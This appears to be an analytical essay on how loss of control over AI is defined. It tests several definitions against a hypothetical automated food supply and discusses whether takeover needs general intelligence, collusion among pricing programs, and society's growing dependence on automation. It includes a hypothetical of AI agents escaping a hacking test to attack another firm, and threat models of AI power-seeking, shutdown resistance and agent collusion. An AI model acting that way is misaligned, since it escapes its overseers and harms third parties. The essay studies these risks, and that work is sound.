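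Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment off the chart as out of scope because their method could not handle its "uncertain nature". Each scenario on the chart needed an estimated cost, and nobody knows how to put a price on losing the ability to shape one's own future. Version 3 would be especially hard to place. On an ordinary day the dependence costs nothing, since the shops are stocked, and this would be true even if it covered the whole world and lasted for ever.

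Another of their concepts, the "state of vulnerability", fits version 3 better. In this state, highly advanced AI systems have enough access, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" that has nothing to do with the system's goals. The food programs are not highly advanced, but a faulty update could start a shortage that nobody knew how to stop. Stix and colleagues also warn that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. In version 3, it might have happened when the last engineer retired, or years earlier, when the country stopped training replacements.

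### Control as reaching goals

Chin and colleagues object that most writers on loss of control never define control. Their own definition is "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, such as every town having bread. It must not be a foregone conclusion, presumably so that people don't count as controlling events that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

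On this account, control mainly means control over what people care about, rather than over a machine. People might control the AI systems around them and still lose control of what they care about. They might also keep that control without directly controlling the systems. This is the basis for the claim that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

They give four requirements for being in control:

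1. People must be able to set goals and reset them, including the smaller goals that serve larger ones. In version 3 the citizens can agree that the north should get food first, but they can't turn this into a new delivery target.
2. They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over. The loop can fail if the sales figures arrive late, if a committee can't make up its mind, or if the lorries arrive after the food has spoiled. In version 3 people can see a problem and decide on a remedy, but they have no way to carry it out.
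3. They need enough variety in their responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. Strength, speed and reach all matter here. The citizens of version 3 have one response to any bad decision by the programs, which is to shut everything down, and it causes a famine.
4. The goals of the subsystems must fit the overall goal and one another. If the warehouse program avoids waste by keeping almost no stock, while the ordering program assumes that the warehouses are full, the shelves may empty even though each program is doing its job.

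One objection is that this definition counts ordinary failures as losses of control, since a strike, a bad harvest or a missed train can all stop people from reliably reaching their goals. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions will lead to "crying wolf" and make policymakers sceptical of the whole subject. Chin and colleagues largely accept that their definition is broad. They write that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense have existed for a long time and that AI far below superintelligence can cause them.

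They reply that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. Losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A shop that can't get strawberries has lost control of its strawberry supply, but the country can still feed itself. Control can also differ between people in the same situation. In version 4 the owner controls the food supply and the government does not, so we can't usefully answer whether "humans" have lost control without specifying which humans we mean.

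I think this reply answers the objection that the definition is trivial, because it now puts a missed train and a famine at different levels. But it doesn't help a legislator much, because a law has to specify how serious a loss must be before anyone has a duty to act, and a definition of control cannot settle that. Apollo at least proposes a threshold on its scale, though a threshold for disempowerment would have to measure something other than money.

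Barrett and colleagues take an intermediate view, drawn from safety engineering. Engineers set safety constraints, which are limits a system must stay within, and the system's controllers have lost control when it goes outside them. This can happen even if every component works as intended. By that test alone, version 3 is not yet a loss of control, because everyone is still eating. But Barrett and colleagues also write that a state is already hazardous if someone's well-being depends on a system that humanity no longer controls. That describes version 3 well, whether or not the hazard ever leads to harm.

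### An imagined escape from a test

The food programs never act against anyone's wishes, so it helps to test the definitions on a case where AI systems do. Suppose a company is testing how well its general-purpose AI agents can hack. Several hundred of them escape the test environment together and attack another firm. The company takes more than a week to find out that its agents are responsible, then shuts them down. The attack costs a few million dollars and injures nobody.

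Hawley and Blumenthal's definition covers this case, because the agents go far beyond their intended scope. The developer-centred definition in Uuk and colleagues also covers it, because the company is not predicting or steering its agents when they attack another firm. The EU wording applies less clearly. The company has failed to direct its models reliably, but the Code defines a type of risk, so the escape would be evidence of that risk rather than meet the definition itself. California's clause would not apply, because nobody dies or is injured.

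This case is not a loss of control under the 2026 Safety Report's definition. The agents operate outside anyone's control for a time, but the company can shut them down once it knows what they are doing, so recovery is neither impossible nor extremely costly.

Apollo's scale classifies incidents only by the harm that occurred. If the attack caused a few million dollars in damage, it would count as a deviation, the same category as an unwanted online purchase. That seems wrong for a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents. Stix and colleagues do say that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but the scale does not measure how the system behaved.

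Chin and colleagues' account describes the case best, though its answer depends on whose control is considered. The company loses control of its test and later regains it, the other firm loses control of its own security, and humanity as a whole can pursue its larger goals much as before.

### Which definitions exclude narrow systems

Version 1 is not loss of control under any of the definitions, because people can replace the programs in time. Version 5 meets most of the definitions if the agent is general-purpose and hard to remove. California's law would also require the agent to be a frontier model and to have hurt somebody. Whether the other versions count depends on how each definition is worded.

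The main question in version 2 is what it means to be able to shut something down. In one sense the staff can, because they could switch the system off this afternoon, but in another sense they can't, just as a pilot can't switch off the engines over the Atlantic. If the second sense is right, people have lost only one of the three abilities in the EU's list, and the wording doesn't make clear whether that is enough to count as loss of control. Chin and colleagues would say that the country still controls its food supply, since it can decide who gets what and carry out that decision.

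Version 4 is not a loss of control by most official definitions, no matter how bad it is for the public. The 2026 Safety Report requires systems to be outside *anyone's* control, and the owner controls these systems.

Version 3 is the most revealing, since some definitions exclude it only because the programs are narrow, while others would exclude it anyway. The last column of the table shows the result for each definition if it also covered narrow systems.

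| Definition | Which systems does it cover? | Does the wording exclude narrow systems? | Would version 3 count if it didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Safety Report, main text | General-purpose AI systems | Yes | By the definition yes, but the section covers only active cases |
| 2026 Safety Report, passive entry | AI systems | No, but the report as a whole is about general-purpose AI | Yes |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Advanced general-purpose AI systems | Yes | Yes |
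| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose AI models | Yes | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | Yes | Only if somebody died or was injured |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI systems | No | No, the programs do as they were told |
| Uuk and colleagues | General-purpose AI agents | Yes | No, they leave out passive cases |
| Chin and colleagues | Anything that affects people's goals | No | Yes |

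Of the three legal definitions, only Hawley-Blumenthal's doesn't exclude narrow systems. Yet it doesn't cover version 3, because the food programs follow their instructions and stay within their intended scope. Under this definition, it might count as loss of control if a bug made the ordering program buy ten times too many onions, but not if a country could never change its orders again.

Replacing the software could also change whether this case counts as a loss of control. Suppose the country replaced all five programs with one general-purpose model that did the same jobs with the same targets, and still nobody could stop or adjust it. The Singapore Consensus would now count this as a loss of control, although the citizens would be no more helpless than before.

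The exclusion of narrow systems is largely a decision about scope. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement other assessments. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) covers only technical safety research, mainly on general-purpose AI. These limits are reasonable for such a large subject, but they are not arguments that narrow systems couldn't leave people without control.

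## Whether taking over requires general intelligence

Official reports on loss of control mostly leave out narrow systems to keep their subject manageable. But there is also a three-premise argument that narrow systems could never take over.

1. To take power, a system has to overcome people who resist it.
2. Those people can respond in any domain. They can cut a cable, change a law, send soldiers or buy from somebody else.
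3. Only a system that can plan across domains, and that has a model of its own position, can deal with all these responses.

If the premises are true, a takeover requires a general system.

The food-supply case shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose the route planner began sending every lorry to one city. The other cities could complain to a minister, hire their own lorries or ask the army to block the depot gates. A criminal gang that had seized the depots could bribe the minister, threaten the hauliers and bargain with the army. The route planner could do none of this, because its data cover only addresses and times and would record a blockade only as a run of late deliveries.

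People often conclude that a takeover requires general intelligence without setting out their premises. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, a short article from an AI news site, argues that the debate over AGI distracts from nearer dangers, but concedes in passing that loss of control does rely on AGI. Its examples of serious harm from narrower AI include a novel bioweapon, large-scale cyberattacks and a dirty bomb. In all three, a person supplies what the model lacks. Somebody has to want the weapon, obtain the materials, pick a target and avoid the police. The examples show that a narrow system can be very dangerous, but not that it could take over by itself.

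### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith describes more exactly what a system would need in order to seek power effectively. He considers systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy.
- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
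- *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a person could.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness, though he says he hasn't investigated them. The five food programs might count as planners too, but they lack strategic awareness because their models don't include people. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner on that basis, because it isn't using the plan to promote an objective of its own.

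A system can have all three properties without being an AGI. It could have a single outstanding skill, such as hacking, as long as it could also plan and understood its own situation. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold below AGI because he wanted conditions that any dangerous system would have to meet, and he accepted that some systems meeting them would be too weak to threaten anybody. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

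These conditions weaken the argument's conclusion. A system that can foresee attempts to switch it off must know something about engineers, budgets and governments, so strategic awareness requires broad knowledge. But a system can know what a court order is without being able to draft one. The need to cope with resistance is therefore a reason to think the system must have broad understanding and be able to plan, but it doesn't show that the system must be able to do most of the cognitive tasks that people do.

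### One overwhelming ability

A system that was good enough at one thing might not need to understand every possible response. Carlsmith himself warns that specialised systems could be very dangerous. One that was highly skilled at hacking and copying itself could spread widely. Others might design a new virus, swing an election through manipulation, or use automated weapons they already controlled.

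How much power a single ability could bring depends on what it can be used to control. Carlsmith points out that the kinds of skill that bring power can shift dramatically as technology and society change. In 1950 the best hacker in the world could not have taken power by hacking, because computers controlled hardly any factories or weapons. Where drones, factories and power stations all accept commands over a network, whoever breaks into the network may gain control of all of them at once. A system that already runs the warehouses doesn't need to break in. Automation can also leave people fewer ways to respond. A government can send soldiers to a warehouse, but they will not get much food out of it if the only record of what is on each shelf is in the software.

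An AI system needs less skill to take over as a society automates more and gives its systems more access. In the extreme case, a single effective tactic might be enough.

The problem with this objection is that someone or something must still choose when and where to use the trick. Even with a tool that opens every lock in a city, a burglar has to decide which houses to enter, what to take and what to do when the police arrive. If a person makes the equivalent decisions in a takeover, that person is taking over, with the narrow system as a weapon. If another AI system makes them, that system has the breadth that the narrow one lacks.

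If nobody decides how to use an ability, it may still do enormous damage, but causing damage is different from having power. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are more like an adversary than most hazards are, because they are good at spreading, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. A computer virus that wiped every hard disk in the world would leave people much less powerful, but it couldn't take advantage of their weakness.

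This difficulty also applies to Carlsmith's dangerous specialists, which have narrow skills but, by hypothesis, still plan and have strategic awareness. They show that a takeover might need only one outstanding skill, but not that the route planner could take over by becoming much better at planning routes.

The choosing might be very simple, though. Suppose the firm that built the ordering program added a rule that stops all orders for a week if anybody connects a rival program. Since food stocks last only six days, the rule might deter every government for years, even though it involves no understanding of governments. But engineers could build a replacement elsewhere, stockpile three weeks of food and then connect the replacement. The rule would not change in response, because its author did all the planning before it was finished, and it covers only what the author foresaw.

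A fixed defence may hold for a long time against people who are frightened or disorganised, but it will probably fail against people who keep trying new approaches, unless something revises it. The more a system already controls, the less planning it needs to stay in place, but it's hard to see how it could need none while its opponents are still learning.

### Many narrow systems acting together

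The breadth might also be spread over many systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that highly advanced AI need not be a single agent. He expected people to automate one task after another, including the tasks that make up AI research. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. One of the services would develop new ones, so if somebody needed a task done that no existing program could do, that service would build a program for it.

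In the food-supply case, this would be like adding a sixth program that could build a working program for any job a customer described. The original five would still be narrow, but the collection would no longer have a fixed list of jobs. It would be general in the sense that it could come to do almost anything.

Drexler doesn't think such a collection would naturally behave like one powerful agent. People who discuss AI safety informally have often assumed that a group of rational AI agents amounts to a single agent, but he considers the case for this "extraordinarily weak". In the standard theory of expected utility, an agent is rational if its choices maximise the expected value of some function that assigns numbers to outcomes. Even a program that never does anything meets this standard, as does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. A translation service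 could therefore be extremely intelligent and perfectly rational without having any aim beyond translating the current sentence.

A group of rational agents isn't necessarily a rational agent itself. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents, and rational agents may settle on an outcome even though another would have been better for all of them. Their customers can also set them against each other, for example by paying one service to propose a plan and a competitor to criticise it. Drexler thinks people can prevent services from colluding, partly because some services would be fixed functions, which can't negotiate or adapt to suit another program's purposes.

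But Drexler concedes that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single AGI. He also worries that troublesome agents could emerge by accident, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, so researchers would have long experience with them before anything very powerful appeared.

Carlsmith also allows that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems could act as a fairly general agent, though he notes that such systems can be hard to coordinate when a task requires several skills. His definition of advanced capability covers many smaller systems working together, and he doesn't rule out a planner whose parts do no planning themselves.

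This objection refutes the claim that a takeover requires a single general program. A takeover could still require generality, because a collection of programs that can plan across domains is general even if none of the individual programs is. The five food programs are not such a collection.

### Whether the services would stay narrow

Drexler's picture also depends on how developers build the services. Carlsmith sees economic reasons for both specialised and general systems. A system that excelled at cancer research but was useless at hacking, investing and persuasion would seem much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. Developers can also tune a specialised system more closely to its task, just as the best cameras are better than phone cameras. But people carry phones because one phone replaces several devices. Similarly, a general robot can keep working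 after the factory changes its product, and one personal assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel.

Training methods may favour generality too. Carlsmith, drawing on the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argues that some jobs offer too little data for a system to learn them directly. Nobody has millions of examples of how to design a good railway system or run a company, so a developer may have to train a general model first and specialise it afterwards.

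*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the original report, accepts much of Drexler's model, perhaps even its core. The paper's main criticism is that he neglected foundation models. A reader of his report could easily imagine developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Drexler's own retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, maintains that his abstract model fits reality quite well, although language models developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

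These two assessments are compatible, because an economy can consist of separate services even if the same general model runs many of them. But a shared model weakens Drexler's case for safety, which relies on services that can compete with and check one another. If the services that propose and criticise a plan are copies of one model, they may share blind spots and cooperate more easily against their customers.

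In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give copying as one reason why groups of AI agents might coordinate better than groups of people. They cite Drexler's services as a precedent for what they call *patchwork AGI*, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

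The example still contains a planner, since the first agent decides what the others do. But Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork AGI might conceivably emerge without one, if agents could find each other and borrow or buy each other's skills. This might happen gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. The network could also hire people for narrow jobs that need expertise or physical work, while setting all the objectives itself.

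Producing a financial report falls far short of general intelligence, and Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a hypothesis about future networks. Its components would also be broader than the food programs, since many of today's agents have broad abilities and are narrow only in how they are deployed. Patchwork AGI therefore gives more support to the idea that several limited generalists could combine into a more general system than to the idea that truly narrow programs could.

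### Pricing programs that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on whether much simpler pricing programs, with no planner, would learn to keep prices high together without being told to. The programs could not communicate and began with no knowledge of the market.

In the basic version, two firms sell competing products in a simulated market, and a separate program sets each firm's price. In every period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly price maximizes the firms' combined profit.

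The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can be in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every situation, it stores a score for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes 3,375 scores. After each period it updates one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

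The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, which is 0.95 in the basic version, determines how much future profit counts. A program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random to test the result. These random choices become rarer over time.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and usually continued a session until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome as a *profit gain*:

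profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The researchers then varied the market and the programs for one representative combination.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
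| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, moderate random changes in demand | 80% |
| Two firms, larger random changes in demand | 70% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two firms, programs that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would pay. To check this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. Prices then rose again, and in most cases returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut lost money overall for the program that made it. Economists call this kind of retaliation a punishment, and it makes undercutting unattractive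 in human cartels.

The results for short-sighted programs and programs with no memory support this explanation. Punishment does little to deter a program that gives future profits little weight, and the profit gain for such programs was only 16%, up to 12 percentage points of which could come from the coarse list of prices. Programs with no memory can't punish anything, and their gains were also modest.

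The programs learned slowly. At the middle of the range of settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices once a minute, that would be more than a year and a half, though prices began to rise much earlier. Calvano and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call their conclusions tentative.

Even so, the experiment bears directly on whether overcoming resistance requires general intelligence. When one program breaks from the arrangement by cutting its price, the other makes the cut unprofitable, although it has no strategic awareness and its only information is two prices. Very narrow systems can therefore learn to defend a joint arrangement that nobody designed, at least against one kind of departure.

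But the programs can defend their collusion only by setting prices. The simulated customers can only buy less, whereas real customers could also complain to a competition authority. The authority might be slow to act, because competition law typically targets explicit agreements and these programs never made one. If it did act, it could fine the firms or ban the software, and the programs couldn't counter either with any of their 15 prices. The owners could also replace the programs at any time. The experiment therefore shows collusion without a general planner, but not a group of programs keeping power over people who want to remove them.

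Newer research on groups of AI agents raises the same concern about much more capable systems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that nobody could predict from studying each agent separately. They propose safeguards but don't test how such agents behave, so extending the concern from pricing programs to a wider economy of agents is still mostly conjecture.

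### When nobody resists

People do not resist systems they are glad to use, but the arguments so far assume that a system must overcome resistance. Transformer gives two examples of harm that involved no struggle. AI's skill with language has upended the job market for translators, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, agreed with its users so readily that it may have played a role in several suicides. Neither system needed a plan for dealing with opposition. Translators had reason to object, but their customers were happy to switch, and the chatbot's users could have closed the window.

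Carlsmith worries less about systems that don't seek power, because the harm they can do is limited by the power they already have, and they won't try to keep that power when people move to take it away. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it threatened humanity's future.

This reasoning is convincing if people can stop the system without serious harm, as in version 1 of the food-supply case. In version 2 they would notice a problem just as easily, but fear of famine would keep them from switching the programs off. People may therefore become powerless through dependence without ever resisting.

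Drexler and Carlsmith disagree about how much people would hand over to AI systems. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. A firm can automate its warehouses while its directors still decide which markets to enter. Carlsmith expects competition to push people to automate more and more long-term work too, such as running factories and companies. Drexler's distinction is reassuring about government and military command but less so about food, because the citizens of version 2 handed over no strategic decisions, only ordering and deliveries, which looked like routine work.

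Whether the argument for generality succeeds therefore depends on what "takeover" means. If a takeover has to be a seizure of power, as Bales holds, a system must overcome anyone who resists. The argument is then fairly strong, although the breadth it requires falls short of AGI and could be spread over several systems. If a willing handover of power also counts as a takeover, the argument's first premise is false.

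### What capability thresholds measure

AI developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds to manage dangerous systems. A developer names a harm, describes what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model. For example, under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

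Such thresholds measure a dangerous skill rather than generality, so a specialised hacking system could also reach them. They are therefore useful for the kinds of harm Transformer warns about. But they describe what one model can do, and Carlsmith's doubt about finding a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient applies to them too. A low threshold will restrict some harmless models, while a high one may miss a model that becomes dangerous in unusual circumstances.

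Testing models one at a time can also miss what they do together. If a tester asked each agent in the financial example to write the whole report alone, all four would fail. The same could happen with a cyberattack if one agent found flaws, another wrote the code to exploit them and a third managed the stolen passwords. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on governing economies of AI agents, describes this as a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. One objective of the framework it proposes is to detect emerging AGI, whether in one system or across many.

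Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information. They acknowledge that patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, in which case detecting it would require tracking trends as well as setting a fixed threshold.

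The pricing experiment suggests that even very simple programs need to be tested in groups. In the basic version, the two programs in each session started out identical, but they settled on exactly the same steady price in only about 28% of sessions. The price and the severity of the punishment varied between sessions, depending on each pair's history. Calvano and colleagues concluded that it may be better to study the strategies in pairs. Someone who examined one program before it met a rival would have found a table of scores and no sign of collusion.

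The danger of a model also depends on where people use it, which its test score doesn't reflect. A model that can break into one type of industrial controller poses little threat to a town that opens its water valves by hand, but a serious threat to a city where that controller runs every pump and nobody remembers how to use the manual controls.

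## How a society comes to depend on a system it cannot stop

A society has a *structural dependence* on a system if stopping the system would cause grave harm before a substitute could be working. Testers can check a capability threshold by examining the system alone, but to measure structural dependence they have to find out what people could still do without the system and how long they would need to replace it. For example, a city can lose the people who know how to work its valves by hand while its pump controller stays the same, and testing the controller won't reveal that loss.

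An organisation can become dependent on a system without giving up any formal power over it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the organisation may keep legal authority over the system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

Stix and colleagues also look beyond a system's abilities and recommend managing loss of control through the setting where people deploy it, its "affordances" (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions. These factors are closer to dependence than abilities are, but affordances and permissions describe what the system can do to its surroundings, and neither changes when the last person who could do the system's job retires.

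### A simple model

A small model shows how dependence can grow around unchanged software. It is an illustration made up for the food-supply case, not a result from the literature, and it uses four numbers:

- *b* is the stock of food, in days of normal supply.
- *m* is the share of normal supply that people need.
- *s* is the share of normal supply that people can deliver without the programs.
- *R* is the number of days they need to restore full supply.

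If *s* is at least as large as *m*, people can manage without the programs indefinitely. If *s* is smaller, they must take the difference from the stocks, which last *b*/(*m* − *s*) days. The dependence is critical when *b*/(*m* − *s*) is less than *R*, because the food then runs out before the supply recovers.

The country has six days of stocks, so *b* = 6. Suppose people need 60% of normal supply and would take 40 days to restore the rest. If they can deliver only 20% without the programs, the stocks last 6/(0.6 − 0.2) = 15 days, which is too short. If the software is the same but they can deliver 50% without it, the stocks last 6/(0.6 − 0.5) = 60 days, which is enough.

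| Share deliverable without the programs (*s*) | Days the stocks last | Critical if *R* = 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No limit | No |
| 50% | 60 | No |
| 40% | 30 | Yes |
| 30% | 20 | Yes |
| 20% | 15 | Yes |
| 0% | 10 | Yes |

Most of the safety margin disappears early. The country loses 30 days when *s* falls from 50% to 40%, but only five more when *s* falls from 20% to zero. The dependence becomes critical just below 45%, when people can still deliver nearly half the normal supply and the fallback probably seems quite strong.

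The model assumes that rationing starts at once, which is too optimistic. If people ate normally for the first three days, the stocks in the 20% case would last 12 days instead of 15. The model also assumes that deliveries stay at 20% until day 40 and then jump back to normal, which is too pessimistic. If deliveries rose steadily from 20% to 100% over those 40 days, they would pass 60% on day 20. The total shortfall would then be only four days' supply, which the stocks would cover. Getting some lorries moving early may therefore matter more than finishing the repair a week sooner.

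### How people lose the alternative

Both *s* and *R* can get worse through a series of decisions that each look sensible. First, staff leave, because a wholesaler that installs the ordering program no longer needs most of its buyers. For a year or two it could probably rehire them, since they still know the farmers and remember what sells before a holiday, but later it can't. *AI Debris* (2026) calls the lasting loss "capability debris" and warns that organisations often expect their old abilities to return when they remove an AI system. By then they may lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own decisions.

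The people who stay lose their skills too. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, using factories and aircraft cockpits where machines do the routine work and people have to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now be an inexperienced operator. People usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal.

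Knowledge also fades, because people learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on monitoring by people who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would lack. A country that tested its manual food system two years after automating it might therefore get a reassuring result that would no longer hold after 20 years.

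Practice can preserve these skills. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The managers presumably saw this as a discipline problem, but it also gave the operators practice. The most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training, and a manager will find that hard to justify for a program that hasn't failed in ten years.

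Dependence is harder to avoid because standard cost-benefit analysis of automation omits the erosion of know-how and the loss of resilience, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes. The paper describes an economic model of a firm that gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because this builds the skill they will need when the AI fails. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people regain a skill far more slowly than they lost it. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a firm that starts training only after a failure will have started too late.

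Next, firms get rid of what the old method needed. They close small depots, throw out the paper stock cards and stop updating the list of farmers' phone numbers. Even skilled people would have to rebuild these things before starting work, so *R* rises as *s* falls. The written plan for running the warehouses by hand may survive. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback is a real safeguard only if a firm staffs it, keeps those staff competent to work without the AI, and exercises it often enough. It calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has scrapped the manual process or let it decay. The official value of *s* might be 50% when the true value is 20%.

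Existing rules may not address this difference. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, finds that existing rules on emergencies and recovery rely on recovery objectives, but none requires an operator to be able to deliver the service without AI. In the model's terms, the rules cover *R* but not *s*.

Suppliers also adopt the same system. Suppose those who use the programs can deliver nothing without them, while the rest deliver as usual. If half the country's supply runs on the programs, *s* is 50% and the stocks last 60 days. If 80% does, *s* is 20% and the stocks last 15 days. The dependence becomes critical when adoption passes 55%, though the firm that takes it past that point does only what earlier buyers did. Wide adoption probably raises *R* as well, because every supplier then needs the same few engineers at once.

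*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a protocol that scores jobs for the harm automation might do, including the fragility that arises when similar automated systems can fail in the same way. In its example, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback and three other systems depending on it scores 0.61 for lost resilience. That is below the protocol's threshold of 0.70, though a combined score still flags the job. Such a score can reflect the systems that depend on a job, but even a careful wholesaler would not learn how many of its competitors had bought the same software if it examined only its own jobs.

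Finally, keeping spare capacity puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose one wholesaler spends 2% of its revenue on a trained manual crew and its rival spends nothing. The rival can charge less every year, while the crew is useful only in the year the programs stop. Even then, much of the benefit goes to people who never bought from the first wholesaler, since they also avoid a famine. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore keep less spare capacity than the country needs.

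### Tight coupling

In his encyclopaedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow calls a system *tightly coupled* when its steps can't wait, their order is fixed, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to build any buffers and substitutes into such a system beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, reorder the work or use a substitute that happens to be available.

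Perrow distinguishes coupling from complexity. A dam is simple enough that engineers can easily understand why part of it failed, but it is tightly coupled because they can't isolate the failure from the rest of the dam. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer is ill, someone else can teach the class, and if a dean makes a bad decision, the university can delay or reverse it.

A food supply can become more tightly coupled without becoming harder to understand. A late lorry is a nuisance when shops order by phone from a dozen wholesalers and keep a week's stock, but it leaves shelves empty when one program times each delivery for the hour the stock will run out.

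People accept tight coupling largely because it is efficient. Perrow notes that Canada's nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American designs, but far less efficient. He also describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by assessing risks well, so it cut its staff of property inspectors and took on riskier properties. The trading profits more than covered the extra losses, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

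But Perrow also gives a reason to doubt pessimistic estimates of dependence. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause a chain of failures around the world. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credits widespread repairs beforehand, and concludes that the world was also less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. People may have alternatives that nobody designed. In the food-supply case, farmers could sell at the gate and neighbours could share vans, so the true value of *s* might be higher than any official plan assumes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone knew the date years in advance and had time to prepare.

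### How many responses people need

The share *s* describes an average day, but on a bad day people also need to be able to respond to different problems in different ways. This is why Chin and colleagues' account of control includes a requirement for variety, which goes back to the *law of requisite variety* in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Ashby presents the law as a game. A disturbance sets the row of a table, a regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The rows might be eight disturbances to the food supply, such as a port strike, a flooded road or a late harvest, and the columns the possible responses. If no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances, each response can keep the shops stocked under at most one of them. Programs with eight responses could in principle handle all eight disturbances,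 but staff who remember only two responses could handle at most two.

More generally, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there are at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. The programs have eight responses to the eight disturbances, so the minimum is 8/8 = 1, and they might keep the shops stocked whatever happens. The staff have only two responses, so there are at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes, and they want only one of them.

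Stocks relax this limit. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

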